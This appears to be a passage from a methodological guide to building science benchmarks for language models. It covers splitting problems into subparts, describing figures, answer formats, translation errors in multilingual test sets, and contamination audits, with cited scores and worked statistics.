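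Part (c) cannot be answered as a separate item. The solver needs the list to calculate the ice pressure, about 2.5 × 10⁶ pascals, and the result of part (b) to see that this pressure is far too low. Another problem on the paper has a subpart that begins "Using your answers to (ii) and (iii)". Lama and colleagues kept the shared background with each subpart but still found replies that lacked context or results from earlier in the problem, a failure they call *context fragmentation*.

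A tester can avoid it by sending the whole problem at once, or by asking the parts in order and keeping the earlier questions and replies in the conversation. Zhao and colleagues tried both methods with four models on four exams. Each cell below gives the whole-problem score, then the part-by-part score.

| Model | International physics (out of 30) | International chemistry (60) | Chinese chemistry (100) | Chinese physics (320) |
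|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.84 → 25.67 | 45.52 → 48.43 | 52.87 → 57.12 | 234.1 → 271.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.19 → 27.30 | 42.02 → 46.45 | 50.94 → 57.44 | 242.4 → 302.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.80 → 25.63 | 33.52 → 33.98 | 39.48 → 46.59 | 285.6 → 289.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.90 → 22.73 | 31.15 → 41.68 | 36.45 → 49.61 | 251.0 → 273.0 |

Asking the questions part by part gave higher scores in all 16 comparisons. The smallest gain, GPT-5.5's half point in international chemistry, could easily be noise, since the same model's scores varied by 1.5 points when the team repeated the 2026 chemistry paper. But noise alone is very unlikely to produce a gain in every comparison. One probable reason is that each part gets its own reply, and so its own allowance of reasoning.

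The effect is large enough to matter for comparisons with people. The gold-medal cut-off at the 2025 chemistry olympiad was 36.6 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 scores below it with one method and above it with the other. Contestants see the whole paper and can look for hints in later parts of a problem, which a model can't do when it receives the parts one at a time. A benchmark that reports medals should therefore state which method it used.

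When a model answers a problem part by part, an early mistake can still spoil the later answers. Guo and colleagues tried to measure this by asking the same chemistry subquestions in three ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 23.2% when it received whole problems, 28.8% when it answered the subquestions in sequence and built on its own earlier answers, and 30.4% when it received the official result of the preceding subquestion instead.

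Splitting up the problem therefore helped more than correcting the previous step. Guo and colleagues attribute each gap to a single cause, but the last comparison changes two things. The model was given the official result of the previous step, but it answered each subquestion without the rest of its earlier work. Losing that work may have lowered its score, so the effect of inherited mistakes could be larger than the 1.6-point gap.

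The builder also has to decide whether to score whole problems or their subparts. Chen and colleagues report both. Their harder test set consists of 90 olympiad problems, with 280 subparts, that Qwen3-8B, a small general model, never solved completely in eight attempts. The model therefore scores 0% on whole problems, but it solved 56% of the subparts at least once.

### Figures

Dropping every question with a figure is simple, but in some sciences it removes a large part of the exam. The alternatives are to send the model the image or to describe it in words. A description also works for models that can't take images.

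Zhao and colleagues compared these options on 12 subquestions that depend on a figure, four from each science. Twelve models that can read images answered each subquestion four times with the original image, four times with a checked description and four times with neither.

| | Original image | Description | No visual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 questions | 72.75% | 71.73% | 49.85% |
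| Physics | 78.82% | 81.57% | 55.47% |
| Chemistry | 53.72% | 48.70% | 17.73% |
| Biology | 85.79% | 84.99% | 76.50% |

Overall, a good description was about as useful as the image, and the one-point difference is within the margin of error. In chemistry, scores were five points higher with the image than with the description (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 9.6). This is plausible because a drawing of a molecule shows exactly which atoms are joined and how they are arranged in space, which is difficult to convey in words. But the estimate comes from only four questions, so one molecule that is hard to describe could account for much of it.

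A description of an image can also make a question easier by giving information the solver should have to work out. When medalists marked GPT-5's answers to the 2025 physics olympiad, they found a case in which the model had the right theory but used the wrong point on the correct curve. A description that stated the value at the right point would have removed that step from the question. Physics was the only science in which scores were higher with descriptions than with images, although that difference too is within the margin of error.

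The biology scores show why it is useful to test models without the figure. Models got more than three quarters of the marks on supposedly image-dependent questions without seeing the images, presumably through background knowledge and some lucky guesses. Other questions have a figure that isn't needed to answer them. Lama and colleagues class the Enceladus problem as image-linked, but its picture is a photograph of the jets, and the calculation uses only numbers from the text. A benchmark's share of questions with images may therefore be a poor measure of how much visual reasoning it tests.

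Chemists can describe a molecule more exactly in SMILES, a notation that writes it as a line of characters, than in prose. Ethanol, for example, is CCO. *ChemExplain* (2026) describes an automatic conversion from drawings to SMILES, although the benchmark keeps its structures as images. One program converts the drawing to a SMILES string, a second redraws the molecule from the string, and a third converts the new drawing to SMILES again. The pipeline discards the structure if the two strings describe molecules less than 85% similar.

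This check has a serious gap because it never compares the redrawn molecule with the original picture. If the first program mistakes a nitrogen atom for a carbon, the second will draw the wrong molecule and the third will read that drawing correctly, so the check will miss the error. The check catches garbled strings, but someone still has to look at the original to catch a plausible misreading.

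### Answer format

Some exam answers are drawings, but many models can only reply in text. *ChemLabs on ChemO* (2025) converts chemistry olympiad tasks such as "draw the structures" into requests for SMILES strings, which represent molecules as text. Chemists redraw the official answers and export them as SMILES, and a program checks whether the atoms and bonds match. The check leaves out a molecule's three-dimensional arrangement if the exam doesn't require it. The conversion preserves most of the chemistry, but a model must also be fluent in SMILES, which the contestants never had to use.

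Converting a question to multiple choice makes grading much easier but also changes the task. The first effect is a *guessing floor*, the average score from blind guessing, which is 25% with four options. If a model knows the answer to a fraction $p$ of the questions and guesses the rest, it will score $p + (1-p)/4$ on average, so a model that knows 60% of the answers will score about 70%.

Random guessing earns an even higher score on true-or-false questions. One 2023 biology olympiad question has five true-or-false parts about an experiment on algae, and six leading models averaged 2.83 out of 5 on it. If each part is worth one point, guessing would average 2.5.

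Options also let a solver eliminate wrong answers without finding the right one. Suppose the gravitational atom came with these choices:

- 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ m
- 6.5 × 10²⁵ m
- 1.2 × 10²⁹ m
- 4.7 × 10³⁰ m

The first is the radius of ordinary hydrogen, and anyone who knows that gravity is much weaker than electricity can rule it out. A guess among the other three is right a third of the time. Those three are harder to separate, because the second comes from swapping the masses and the fourth from using $h$ instead of ħ. A model that makes some other mistake can still try again when its result isn't on the list, whereas an open-ended question has no list to check against.

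Yang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 46 points lower on PhysOlym-A, a set of open-ended problems, than on PhyX, a multiple-choice set. PhyX is a public set of illustrated physics questions with four options each. PhysOlym-A is Yang's own collection of 500 physics olympiad problems, only one of which Yang found in the four public benchmarks checked.

| Model | PhyX (multiple choice) | OlympiadBench physics (open-ended) | PhysOlym-A (open-ended) |
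|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.7% | 50.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1% | 37.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 70.4% | 19.7% | 19.5% |

The 46-point difference cannot be attributed to multiple choice alone. By the formula above, blind guessing would account for only about 7 points, though eliminating wrong options could add more. The problems also differ, since PhyX has school and early university questions while PhysOlym-A has competition problems. Models are also more likely to have seen PhyX's problems in training, because it is an established public benchmark. They may have seen the originals of PhysOlym-A's problems too, since these come from public olympiad archives and training handouts.

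Scoring and conversion may widen the gap further. A multi-part problem in PhysOlym-A counts as correct only if every part is right, and 13.9% of the items have no usable reference answer because the official solution is only a marking scheme or refers to a figure. If those items count as failures, even a perfect model could not score above about 86%.

Yang attributes most of Claude's drop between PhyX and OlympiadBench to format and genre, and most of the further drop on PhysOlym-A to novelty and the removal of overlapping problems. The other models' results make that division doubtful, because GPT-4o lost 51 points at the first step and almost nothing at the second, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost heavily at both. Every pair of sets in the comparison differs in more than one respect, so the scores can't show how much each cause contributes. To isolate the effect of format, a tester would have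 to give the same model the same problems with and without answer options.

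## Translating questions without changing them

Many good science questions exist in only one language. Yang collected 418 problems from the Estonian Physics Olympiad, and 217 of them exist only in Estonian. Chinese competitions and university exams supply far more such questions. Builders have to translate them for use in an English benchmark. Other builders translate out of English, because most well-known benchmarks are in English and many people question models in other languages.

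A translated question normally keeps the reference answer of the original. If the translation changes the problem, a model can solve the new problem correctly and still be marked wrong.

### Small slips with large effects

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ARC, a set of school science questions. The English question is about stopping in a shorter distance, but the Danish version refers to a shorter time. The two versions can have different answers. With constant braking $a$, a vehicle moving at speed $v$ stops after a distance $v^2/2a$ and a time $v/a$. A van that brakes at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s therefore stops in a shorter distance than a car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s (25 metres rather than 40), but takes longer to do so (5 seconds rather than 4).

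In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found similar errors in MGSM, a set of 250 arithmetic word problems professionally translated into ten languages. Here are some examples from both papers.

| English original | Meaning of the translation | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Girls who are *not* in the scouts | Girls who are in the scouts | German |
| An orange costs 5 *less* than a watermelon | An orange costs 5 *times* less | German |
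| Round prices to the *nearest* dollar | Round prices *up* to the next dollar | German |
| Feet and cubic feet | Metres and cubic metres | Slovenian |

All of these can read well in the new language, so someone who sees only the translation has little reason to suspect a mistake. A translator who changes the unit also has to convert the numbers, because a cubic metre is about 35 cubic feet.

Number formats can also change a question in translation. An English reader would read "1,500 m" as 1.5 kilometres, but a German reader would read it as 1.5 metres. Chinese has a single character for 100 million, so a translator can easily be off by a factor of ten.

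Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) warn in *Recovered in Translation* that gendered word endings in multiple-choice questions can reveal the right option or point to a wrong one. For example, a French question that ends in the feminine article "une" rules out "proton", "neutron" and "électron", but fits "molécule".

### The Estonian–English test

The organisers of the Estonian olympiad issued official English translations of 201 of the problems in Yang's collection. Yang gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 both versions of 59 problems and used a rule-based grader to check all the replies against the same reference answers. The model solved 18 problems in Estonian (30.5%) and 8 in English (13.6%).

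| | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in Estonian** | 5 | 13 |
| **Wrong in Estonian** | 3 | 38 |

Only the 16 problems with different outcomes provide evidence of a difference between the two languages. If the language made no difference, each of these problems would be equally likely to favour either language, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur about 2.1% of the time. Yang also reports a probability of 1.1%, about half as large because it counts only splits in favour of Estonian. The 2.1% figure is better unless a tester had predicted the direction beforehand. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 5 to 29 points, so its direction is fairly secure but its size remains uncertain.

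Yang attributes the difference to shifts of wording, idiom and notation in translation. The result fits at least three other explanations.

The English versions may leave out a detail. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah, 2026) reports that a model translating long training examples silently dropped whole passages from a small share of them. The olympiad's official translations are less likely to lose whole passages, but a translator may still shorten a description that a solver needs.

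Claude may also have seen the Estonian originals in training. They and their solutions are in a public archive of competitions held between 2004 and 2018. Yang's contamination audit can't determine whether it did, because the audit compares question sets with each other, without access to Claude's training data.

The grader could also be responsible. Estonian uses a decimal comma, so if the shared reference answers kept it, a rule-based grader might have rejected some correct English replies that used a decimal point.

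Each explanation predicts something different, so further tests on the same 59 problems could separate them.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The translation changed the meaning | Commission a new English translation from a physicist | The English score rises |
| The translation left out a detail | Restore anything missing from the official English text | The English score rises |
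| The model remembers the originals | Change the numbers in both versions | The Estonian lead shrinks |
| The grader treated the replies differently | Have a specialist mark both sets by hand | The Estonian lead shrinks |

Without these tests, memorization seems at least as plausible an explanation as bad translation. The model failed in English on 13 of the 18 problems it had solved in Estonian, and the official translations would have to be very poor to account for most of those failures.

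Yang plans to repeat the comparison with small open models that are weak in Estonian, and expects them to score higher in English. That would show that the Estonian advantage depends on the model, but it wouldn't explain Claude's result, because a model with weak Estonian will score poorly on the originals whatever the quality of the translations.

### Machine translation into 20 EU languages

Thellmann and colleagues used a much larger set of questions to estimate how much translation errors lower scores. The questions came from English benchmarks that the translation service DeepL had translated into 20 official EU languages.

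The first step was to find a way to detect translation errors. Professional translators, one for each of nine languages, read 25 passages each. They highlighted the faulty words, labelled each error as a problem of accuracy or of fluency and style, rated it major or minor, and wrote a corrected version. Four language models and xCOMET-XXL, a program built to find translation errors, then marked the same passages. GPT-5.2 came closest to the translators, with an agreement score (F1) of 0.55, where 1 means both highlighted essentially the same stretches of text. The other three models and xCOMET-XXL scored between 0.13 and 0.28.

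Some flaws were already in the English. One ARC question has "terrestrial plants" where it should have "terrestrial planets", and the German version faithfully repeats the mistake. To avoid blaming the translation for such cases, Thellmann and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark flaws in the English questions separately. They then fitted this equation to 4,993 answers that eight models gave to 651 translated questions:

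$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\beta_T T + \beta_S S + \beta_E E + C)$$

- $T$ is 1 if the translation contains a marked error, and 0 otherwise.
- $S$ is 1 if the English original contains a marked flaw.
- $E$ is 1 if the same model answered the English version correctly.
- $C$ allows for differences between languages, benchmarks and models.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

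The coefficient $\beta_T$ measures how answers to faulty translations differ from answers to clean ones, with the other terms in the equation held constant. A translation error was associated with a drop of about 6 to 8 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, depending on which language model had marked the errors. Among questions that the tested model had answered correctly in English, the drop was about 6 to 11 points. Flaws in the English were associated with a drop of nearly 4 points, but that estimate was generally too uncertain to rule out zero.

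63% of the answers were to translations that GPT-5.2 marked as having at least one error. Multiplying this share by GPT-5.2's estimated loss of 6.8 points per faulty translation gives an average loss of about 4 points on the whole test.

These figures are correlations. A long question gives a translator more chances to make mistakes and may also be harder to follow in a language the model knows less well, which would make translation errors look more harmful than they are. Unreliable marking probably makes them look less harmful, because it puts some faulty translations in the clean group. The drop is still a useful comparison for the Estonian test. Even if all 59 English versions contained an error of average severity, the loss would be 6 to 11 points, which is less than 17. That loss would be within the confidence interval, though, and one wrong word may do more harm in an olympiad problem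 than in a school question.

Thellmann and colleagues also used the equation to predict each model's score with all the translation errors removed. The predicted scores were 1 to 4.6 points higher, and the ranking of the models barely changed. However, the equation has a single $\beta_T$ for all eight models, so it assumes that errors affect them in much the same way, and removing the errors had little chance of changing the ranking. A better test would be to repair the translations and compare scores before and after.

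### MGSM before and after repair

Peter and colleagues did this for MGSM. In their first test, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French. A model that is better at arithmetic in Swahili than in French would be very odd, given how much more French text there is to learn from, so they looked for faults in the test.

Some of the French questions contained translation errors. The other fault was in the parser, the part of the grader that finds the final number in a reply. It deleted every comma and treated a full stop as a decimal point. If a model wrote a price as "18,00", as is usual in French, the parser read 1800. If it wrote two thousand as "2.000", the parser read 2.

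Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and the parser separately, so we can see the effect of each correction. These are the French scores of four models.

| Model | Neither corrected | Parser only | Questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4% | 91.2% | 90.4% | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.4% | 91.2% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
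| DeepSeek V3 | 91.2% | 91.2% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Both corrections together cut GPT-5's gap between English and French from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions out of 250.

The two faults affected the ranking differently. Once the parser was fixed, correcting the questions raised all four scores by similar amounts, between 7.6 and 8.8 points. This directly supports the conclusion that Thellmann and colleagues drew from their equation. Fixing the parser alone raised GPT-5's score by ten points and left DeepSeek V3's unchanged, presumably because the two models write numbers differently. On the uncorrected French test, DeepSeek V3 led GPT-5 by 11 points, mostly because of how the parser handled punctuation in numbers.

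The parser could distort scores even more in other scripts. The open model Gemma 3 27B often answered Bengali questions in Bengali numerals, which the original parser couldn't handle. The model scored 45.2% with the original parser and 86.4% with the new one on the same questions.

The way translations were repaired probably makes the remaining gaps look a little too small. Peter and colleagues retranslated a question when most strong models failed it, then checked whether models could solve the new version. If not, they translated it again or reworded the English. This procedure catches errors that make questions harder, but misses those that make them easier or that models can work around. One German problem had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", and most models guessed what it meant, so the error was found only when a person read the text.

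The corrected set is also so easy for the best models that it can hardly show a difference between languages. Weaker models' scores still differ between languages. GPT OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili after both corrections.

Translated science questions have had similar problems. Lasbordes and colleagues used existing translations of GPQA Diamond and found a few malformed questions that lowered scores in languages other than English. They had Claude Opus 4.7 review the set and rewrite those questions before testing their own models.

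### Parallel sets and what they can separate

A *parallel set* contains the same questions in two or more languages. Each question is compared with its own translations, so a difference in scores can't arise because one language happened to get harder problems.

*OlymMATH*, a mathematics set, is a carefully made example. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2025) took 200 olympiad-level problems from printed Chinese magazines, textbooks and competition papers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated them into English, GPT-4o refined the drafts, and two expert annotators checked the translations. Here are some average scores on the harder half.

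| Model | Chinese original | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 55.4% | 58.4% |
| o3-mini (high) | 32.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28.1% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.9% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 5.8% | 16.9% |

Most models did better on the English translation, the opposite of the Estonian result. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because English dominates the training data. The gap ranges from 11 points in favour of English for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to nearly 2 points in favour of Chinese for o3-mini, so a language gap measured on one model is weak evidence of the gap on another.

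For strong models, the difficulty of a translated problem usually lies in the reasoning. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, classified one Qwen3 model's mistakes on competition mathematics in 11 languages. Most were errors of logic or calculation, and few came from misunderstanding the question. The models they studied also reasoned mostly in English, whatever the language of the question. So if a strong model scores very differently on two language versions of a problem, it makes sense to check both texts and the grader before concluding that the model can't read the language.

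One parallel set still can't separate a model's skill in a language from the quality of the translation. *Astro-QA* could support a better design because its questions come from both English and Chinese sources. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *An astronomical question answering dataset for evaluating large language models*, assembled 3,082 astronomy questions in the two languages. The English sources include the US astronomy olympiad and MMLU, and the Chinese sources include the Chinese olympiad and the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike.

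Suppose a model scores $L$ points higher in English than in Chinese, and $D$ points lower on translated questions than on originals. Its English score is then higher by $L + D$ on questions first written in English and by $L - D$ on questions first written in Chinese. If these gaps are 9 and 3 points, $L$ is 6 and $D$ is 3. The calculation assumes that translation lowers scores equally in both directions. $D$ also includes any effect of memorization, since a model is more likely to have seen the original question than its translation.

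To do this, a tester has to know which version came first. *Astro-QA* (Li, 2025), the record that accompanies the data files, lists a number, question, answer and explanation for each item. Adding a field for the original language would make the set considerably more useful.

Another option is to compare two translations into the same language, which keeps the model's language skill constant. Yukhymenko and colleagues retranslated four benchmarks into several eastern and southern European languages and tested small open models on the old and new versions. Average scores rose by 0.9 points on MMLU, 2.4 on ARC and 3.4 on Winogrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to. A translation that gives away answers also raises scores, so the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare the MMLU translations directly. In Ukrainian, it preferred the new version 8,750 times and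 the old one 2,016 times.

### A procedure for translating a question set

1. *Keep the original.* Store it beside the translation, with its language, its source and the name of the translator or model.
2. *Translate the whole item together.* A translator who sees the question and the options at once can make the grammar fit all of them. If a model translates, ask for several drafts and have a model rank them. Yukhymenko and colleagues repeat the ranking so that each draft appears once in every position, because the order of the drafts influences the choice.
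3. *Check units and symbols.* A program can list every number, unit and symbol in both versions and flag differences. A person should then compare the small words that a program may miss, such as "not", "at most" and "times less".
4. *Translate it back.* Skorobogat and colleagues use round trips to test models, but the same method can test a question. If a "not" has disappeared when the text returns to its original language, the translation probably lost it. A clean round trip is weaker evidence, since the second translation can repair a mistake in the first.
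5. *Have a specialist solve the translation blind.* The specialist should see neither the original nor the reference answer, and should write down anything that seems odd. People can work around a wrong word just as models can, so a correct answer alone isn't enough. If the specialist's answer differs from the reference, compare the two texts before changing either, since the original may be at fault.
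6. *Score both versions.* Use the same models, settings and number of attempts, with a grader that accepts the number formats of both languages.
7. *Report the paired difference.* Give the number of questions that a model solved in only one version, as well as the two averages.

Suppose a model attempts 100 physics problems in Chinese and in English translation, with these results.

| | Right in English | Wrong in English |
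|---|---|---|
| **Right in Chinese** | 50 | 14 |
| **Wrong in Chinese** | 4 | 32 |

The model scores 64% in Chinese and 54% in English. With $n$ questions, of which $b$ are right only in the original and $c$ only in the translation, the difference is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Here the difference is 10 points and the standard error is 4.1, so the 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 18 points. If a tester treated the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions, the interval would be about −4 to 24 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

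The table also narrows the search for faulty translations. A specialist can start with the 14 problems that the model solved only in Chinese and compare the two texts line by line. The 4 that it solved only in English need the same check, because a translation can also make a problem easier by adding a hint.

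## Finding and limiting contamination from public sources

A benchmark built from public exams and course materials may test a model on questions that were in its training data. Ansari and colleagues tested three physics benchmarks that draw on public material, and they note this risk for all three. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outside testers can rarely check for overlap directly.

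### How public problems reach training data

The simplest route to contamination is direct copying, when a web crawler picks up an exam paper, a benchmark's data file or a page that quotes a question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several other routes, including blog posts, teaching materials, worked solutions, question-and-answer sets for fine-tuning, and deliberate training on test questions to raise a score.

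One team's benchmark can also become another team's training data. Yang collected problems for training Physics-R1, a physics model, from nine families of sources, including the forum Physics Stack Exchange and the benchmarks UGPhysics and PhysReason. In one late check, Yang removed 804 records, mostly because they matched PhysReason questions.

Developers also use language models to rewrite existing problems as new training examples. Deleting the original question then isn't enough, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions can remain (*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, 2026). Yet many filters look only for shared wording. The developers of K2-Horizon, a family of open models, searched for matching eight-token sequences and found contamination in at most 0.026% of documents in any part of their data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) acknowledges that this filter misses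 paraphrased or translated questions. For example, it would miss an Estonian olympiad problem if the benchmark contained only the English version.

Filters can miss much of the contamination in training data. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model with published training data, had filtered that data, but Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. They also looked for *semantic duplicates*, training examples that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model enough to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the competition programming problems they checked. They ran several published filters on these duplicates, and none removed more than 6.5%. The rate for science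 questions may differ, but there is little reason to expect the filters to remove a much larger share of reworded physics exercises.

### What contamination proves about a score

Finding a question in the training data doesn't prove that the model has memorised it. Olmo 3 scored only 37% on a random half of ZebraLogic, even though about half of the full set was in its training data. The copies were in the data for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and is rewarded for right answers. This may cause less memorisation than training on worked solutions. A model may also solve a question from its training data without relying on memory.

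Contamination can also raise scores on questions that were never in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, in half and trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both halves. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates made little difference. Olmo 3's score on TrueDetective, a related set of mysteries, did not rise, but it was close to chance, so this is weak evidence that the improvement was confined to MuSR.

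In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed 500 rewritten puzzles into 10,000 training examples. Three models trained on this mixture scored about 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than the same models trained without the rewrites. Deleting contaminated questions from a benchmark may therefore still leave an inflated score, because the contamination may have made the remaining questions easier too.

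### The Physics-R1 audit

Yang compared training problems with test questions in three stages:

1. *Word overlap.* A program splits each problem into overlapping five-word sequences, or *5-grams*, and flags pairs with a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.4.
2. *Similar meaning.* An embedding model converts each problem into a list of 1,024 numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The program flags pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction.
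3. *Judgement.* A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the flagged pairs. It separates near-duplicates, which are the same problem reworded or with new numbers, from different problems on the same topic. Yang removes only the near-duplicates.

The *Jaccard overlap* of two sets $A$ and $B$ is the number of members they share divided by the number of different members in both together:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

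The sentence "A stone falls from a height of 20 metres" and its paraphrase "A stone drops from a height of 20 metres" each have five 5-grams.

| Original | Paraphrase | Same? |
|---|---|---|
| a stone falls from a | a stone drops from a | No |
| stone falls from a height | stone drops from a height | No |
| falls from a height of | drops from a height of | No |
| from a height of 20 | from a height of 20 | Yes |
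| a height of 20 metres | a height of 20 metres | Yes |

The sentences share two of their eight distinct 5-grams, so the overlap is 0.25. One synonym gets this sentence past the word-overlap stage. A longer problem needs more changes, but not many. A 104-word problem has 100 5-grams, and each replaced word changes up to five of them. Nine well-spaced synonyms leave 55 shared 5-grams out of 145, an overlap of 0.38. Yang gives a real example from UGPhysics, a paraphrase with a Jaccard overlap of 0.31 and a cosine similarity of 0.91, which only the embedding stage caught.

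Yang audited three public training pools against six physics test sets, and the word-overlap stage found nothing in any of them. In SciInstruct, a pool of about 42,000 physics and chemistry problems, the embedding stage then flagged 4,846 pairs, and the judge classed 134 of these as near-duplicates.

| Cosine similarity | Pairs | Near-duplicates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 17 | 17 | 100% |
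| 0.90 to 0.95 | 127 | 10 | 7.9% |
| 0.87 to 0.90 | 1,159 | 54 | 4.7% |
| 0.85 to 0.87 | 3,543 | 53 | 1.5% |

The 17 pairs in the top row are hard to dispute, but the total of 134 is less certain. Most of the near-duplicates come from the two lowest bands, where a small error rate could greatly change the count. Mislabeling 1.5% of same-topic pairs as near-duplicates would account for all 53 in the bottom row. That rate is quite possible, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that their own first judge mislabeled up to 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. Yang checked some verdicts by hand but has not yet tested the judge against human labels. The count could also be too low, because the judge was not given pairs below 0.85.

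The direct effect on scores is probably modest. Of the 134 pairs, 46 involve a 1,000-question subset of PhyX. Even if each pair involved a different question and a model trained on SciInstruct had memorized all 46, its PhyX score would rise by at most 4.6 points. The limit is higher for the physics part of another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, where 7 pairs involve a set of only 60 questions.

Yang also tested how much the cutoff affects the detected rate by running the first two stages on 1,679 training records and 500 test questions.

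| Rule | Records flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap only | 56 | 3.3% |
| Word overlap, or cosine of at least 0.90 | 79 | 4.7% |
| Word overlap, or cosine of at least 0.85 | 148 | 8.8% |
| Word overlap, or cosine of at least 0.80 | 455 | 27.1% |

The 56 records that the word-overlap stage caught were all exact copies once the program removed differences in formatting. Moving the Jaccard cutoff between 0.3 and 0.5 didn't change the result, but moving the cosine cutoff changed it almost sixfold. Yang attributes the rise from 3.3% to 8.8% to paraphrased copies. However, these figures don't include the judge's verdicts, and the share of flagged items that are real near-duplicates varies widely. It was 2.8% in SciInstruct, but 100% among the 69 records Yang inspected in the Physics-R1 training pool that the embedding stage had matched to PhyX. The 27.1% figure almost certainly includes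 many problems that only share a topic.

A cutoff also means little without the name of the embedding model. In a comparison of 14,294 training records with Yang's own test set, a cutoff of 0.85 flagged 763 records with the chosen model and 514 with one from OpenAI.

The judge's two categories could be finer. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a judge that separates *answer leakage*, where solving the training problem gives the test answer, from *method leakage*, where the two problems need the same method but differ in details or numbers. The judge also rates the unfair advantage from 0 to 4. Separating the two kinds of leakage is useful for course questions because students are supposed to have practised the method before the exam.

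### Release dates

Such an audit requires access to the training data, which outside testers don't have for most leading models. They can instead compare a model's release date with an exam's date, because a model can't have learned from an exam paper that became public after its training ended.

Zhao and colleagues applied this test to ScienceArena and found that only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, clearly passed. Google released its stable version on 17 June 2025, before the theory exams of the international chemistry olympiad on 10 July and the physics olympiad on 21 July. Olympiad medalists marked the model's answers.

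| 2025 olympiad | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gold-medal cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 24.1 out of 30 | 23.4 |
| Chemistry | 36.71 out of 60 | 36.6 |

According to a caption in the same paper, all five models in this comparison were released before the competitions, but OpenAI released one of them, GPT-5, in August 2025. The fourteen newer models in the main comparison came out between December 2025 and May 2026, too late for the 2025 exams to be a clean test of them. They were officially released before the July 2026 olympiads, but Zhao and colleagues don't count the 2026 results as clean tests either. They used the models through an online service and couldn't establish exactly which versions it was running, and a developer can update a model without changing its name.

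Even the Gemini result has limits. The model was released too early to have trained on the exam paper, but it could have trained on an older problem that the jury adapted. Its chemistry score was also only 0.11 points above the gold cut-off. Claude Opus 4.7's total varied by almost 5 points in repeated runs on the 2026 chemistry paper, so another run of Gemini might well have missed gold.

Comparing a model's scores on exams from before and after its release is not a reliable way to measure contamination. All fourteen newer models scored higher on the 2026 physics exam than on the 2025 one, the opposite of what contamination alone would produce. The exams may differ in difficulty, and Zhao and colleagues used different rules for images and grading in 2026. Such differences could also cause a drop from an old exam to a new one.

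### Changing the numbers

A model that has memorized an answer should fail when a tester changes the numbers in the question. *SciDA* (Zhou, Miao and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 olympiad-level problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Annotators marked the quantities that could change and wrote a program to calculate the answer to each problem. The team tested 14 models on the original values and on five sets of random values.

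| Model | Original values | Random values | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52.2% | 36.9% | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.0% | 32.8% | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 28.5% | 12.1% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.1% | 27.0% | 19.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, able to run code | 49.8% | 38.3% | 11.6 |

Zhou and colleagues regard the drops as strong evidence of widespread contamination, but the random values also made the problems harder, because exam writers often choose numbers that work out neatly. If gravity is 10 m/s², a stone takes exactly 2 seconds to fall 20 metres, because $\sqrt{2\times20/10}=2$. From 37.3 metres, it takes $\sqrt{7.46}$, or about 2.73 seconds. The physics is the same, but a model that calculates in text has more chances to make an arithmetic mistake.

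The team's own results support this explanation. They read two models' wrong answers to the randomized problems and found that calculation errors made up at least two thirds of the mistakes in every subject except biology. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run code cut its drop from 19 points to 12, so arithmetic probably accounts for at least two fifths of the original drop.

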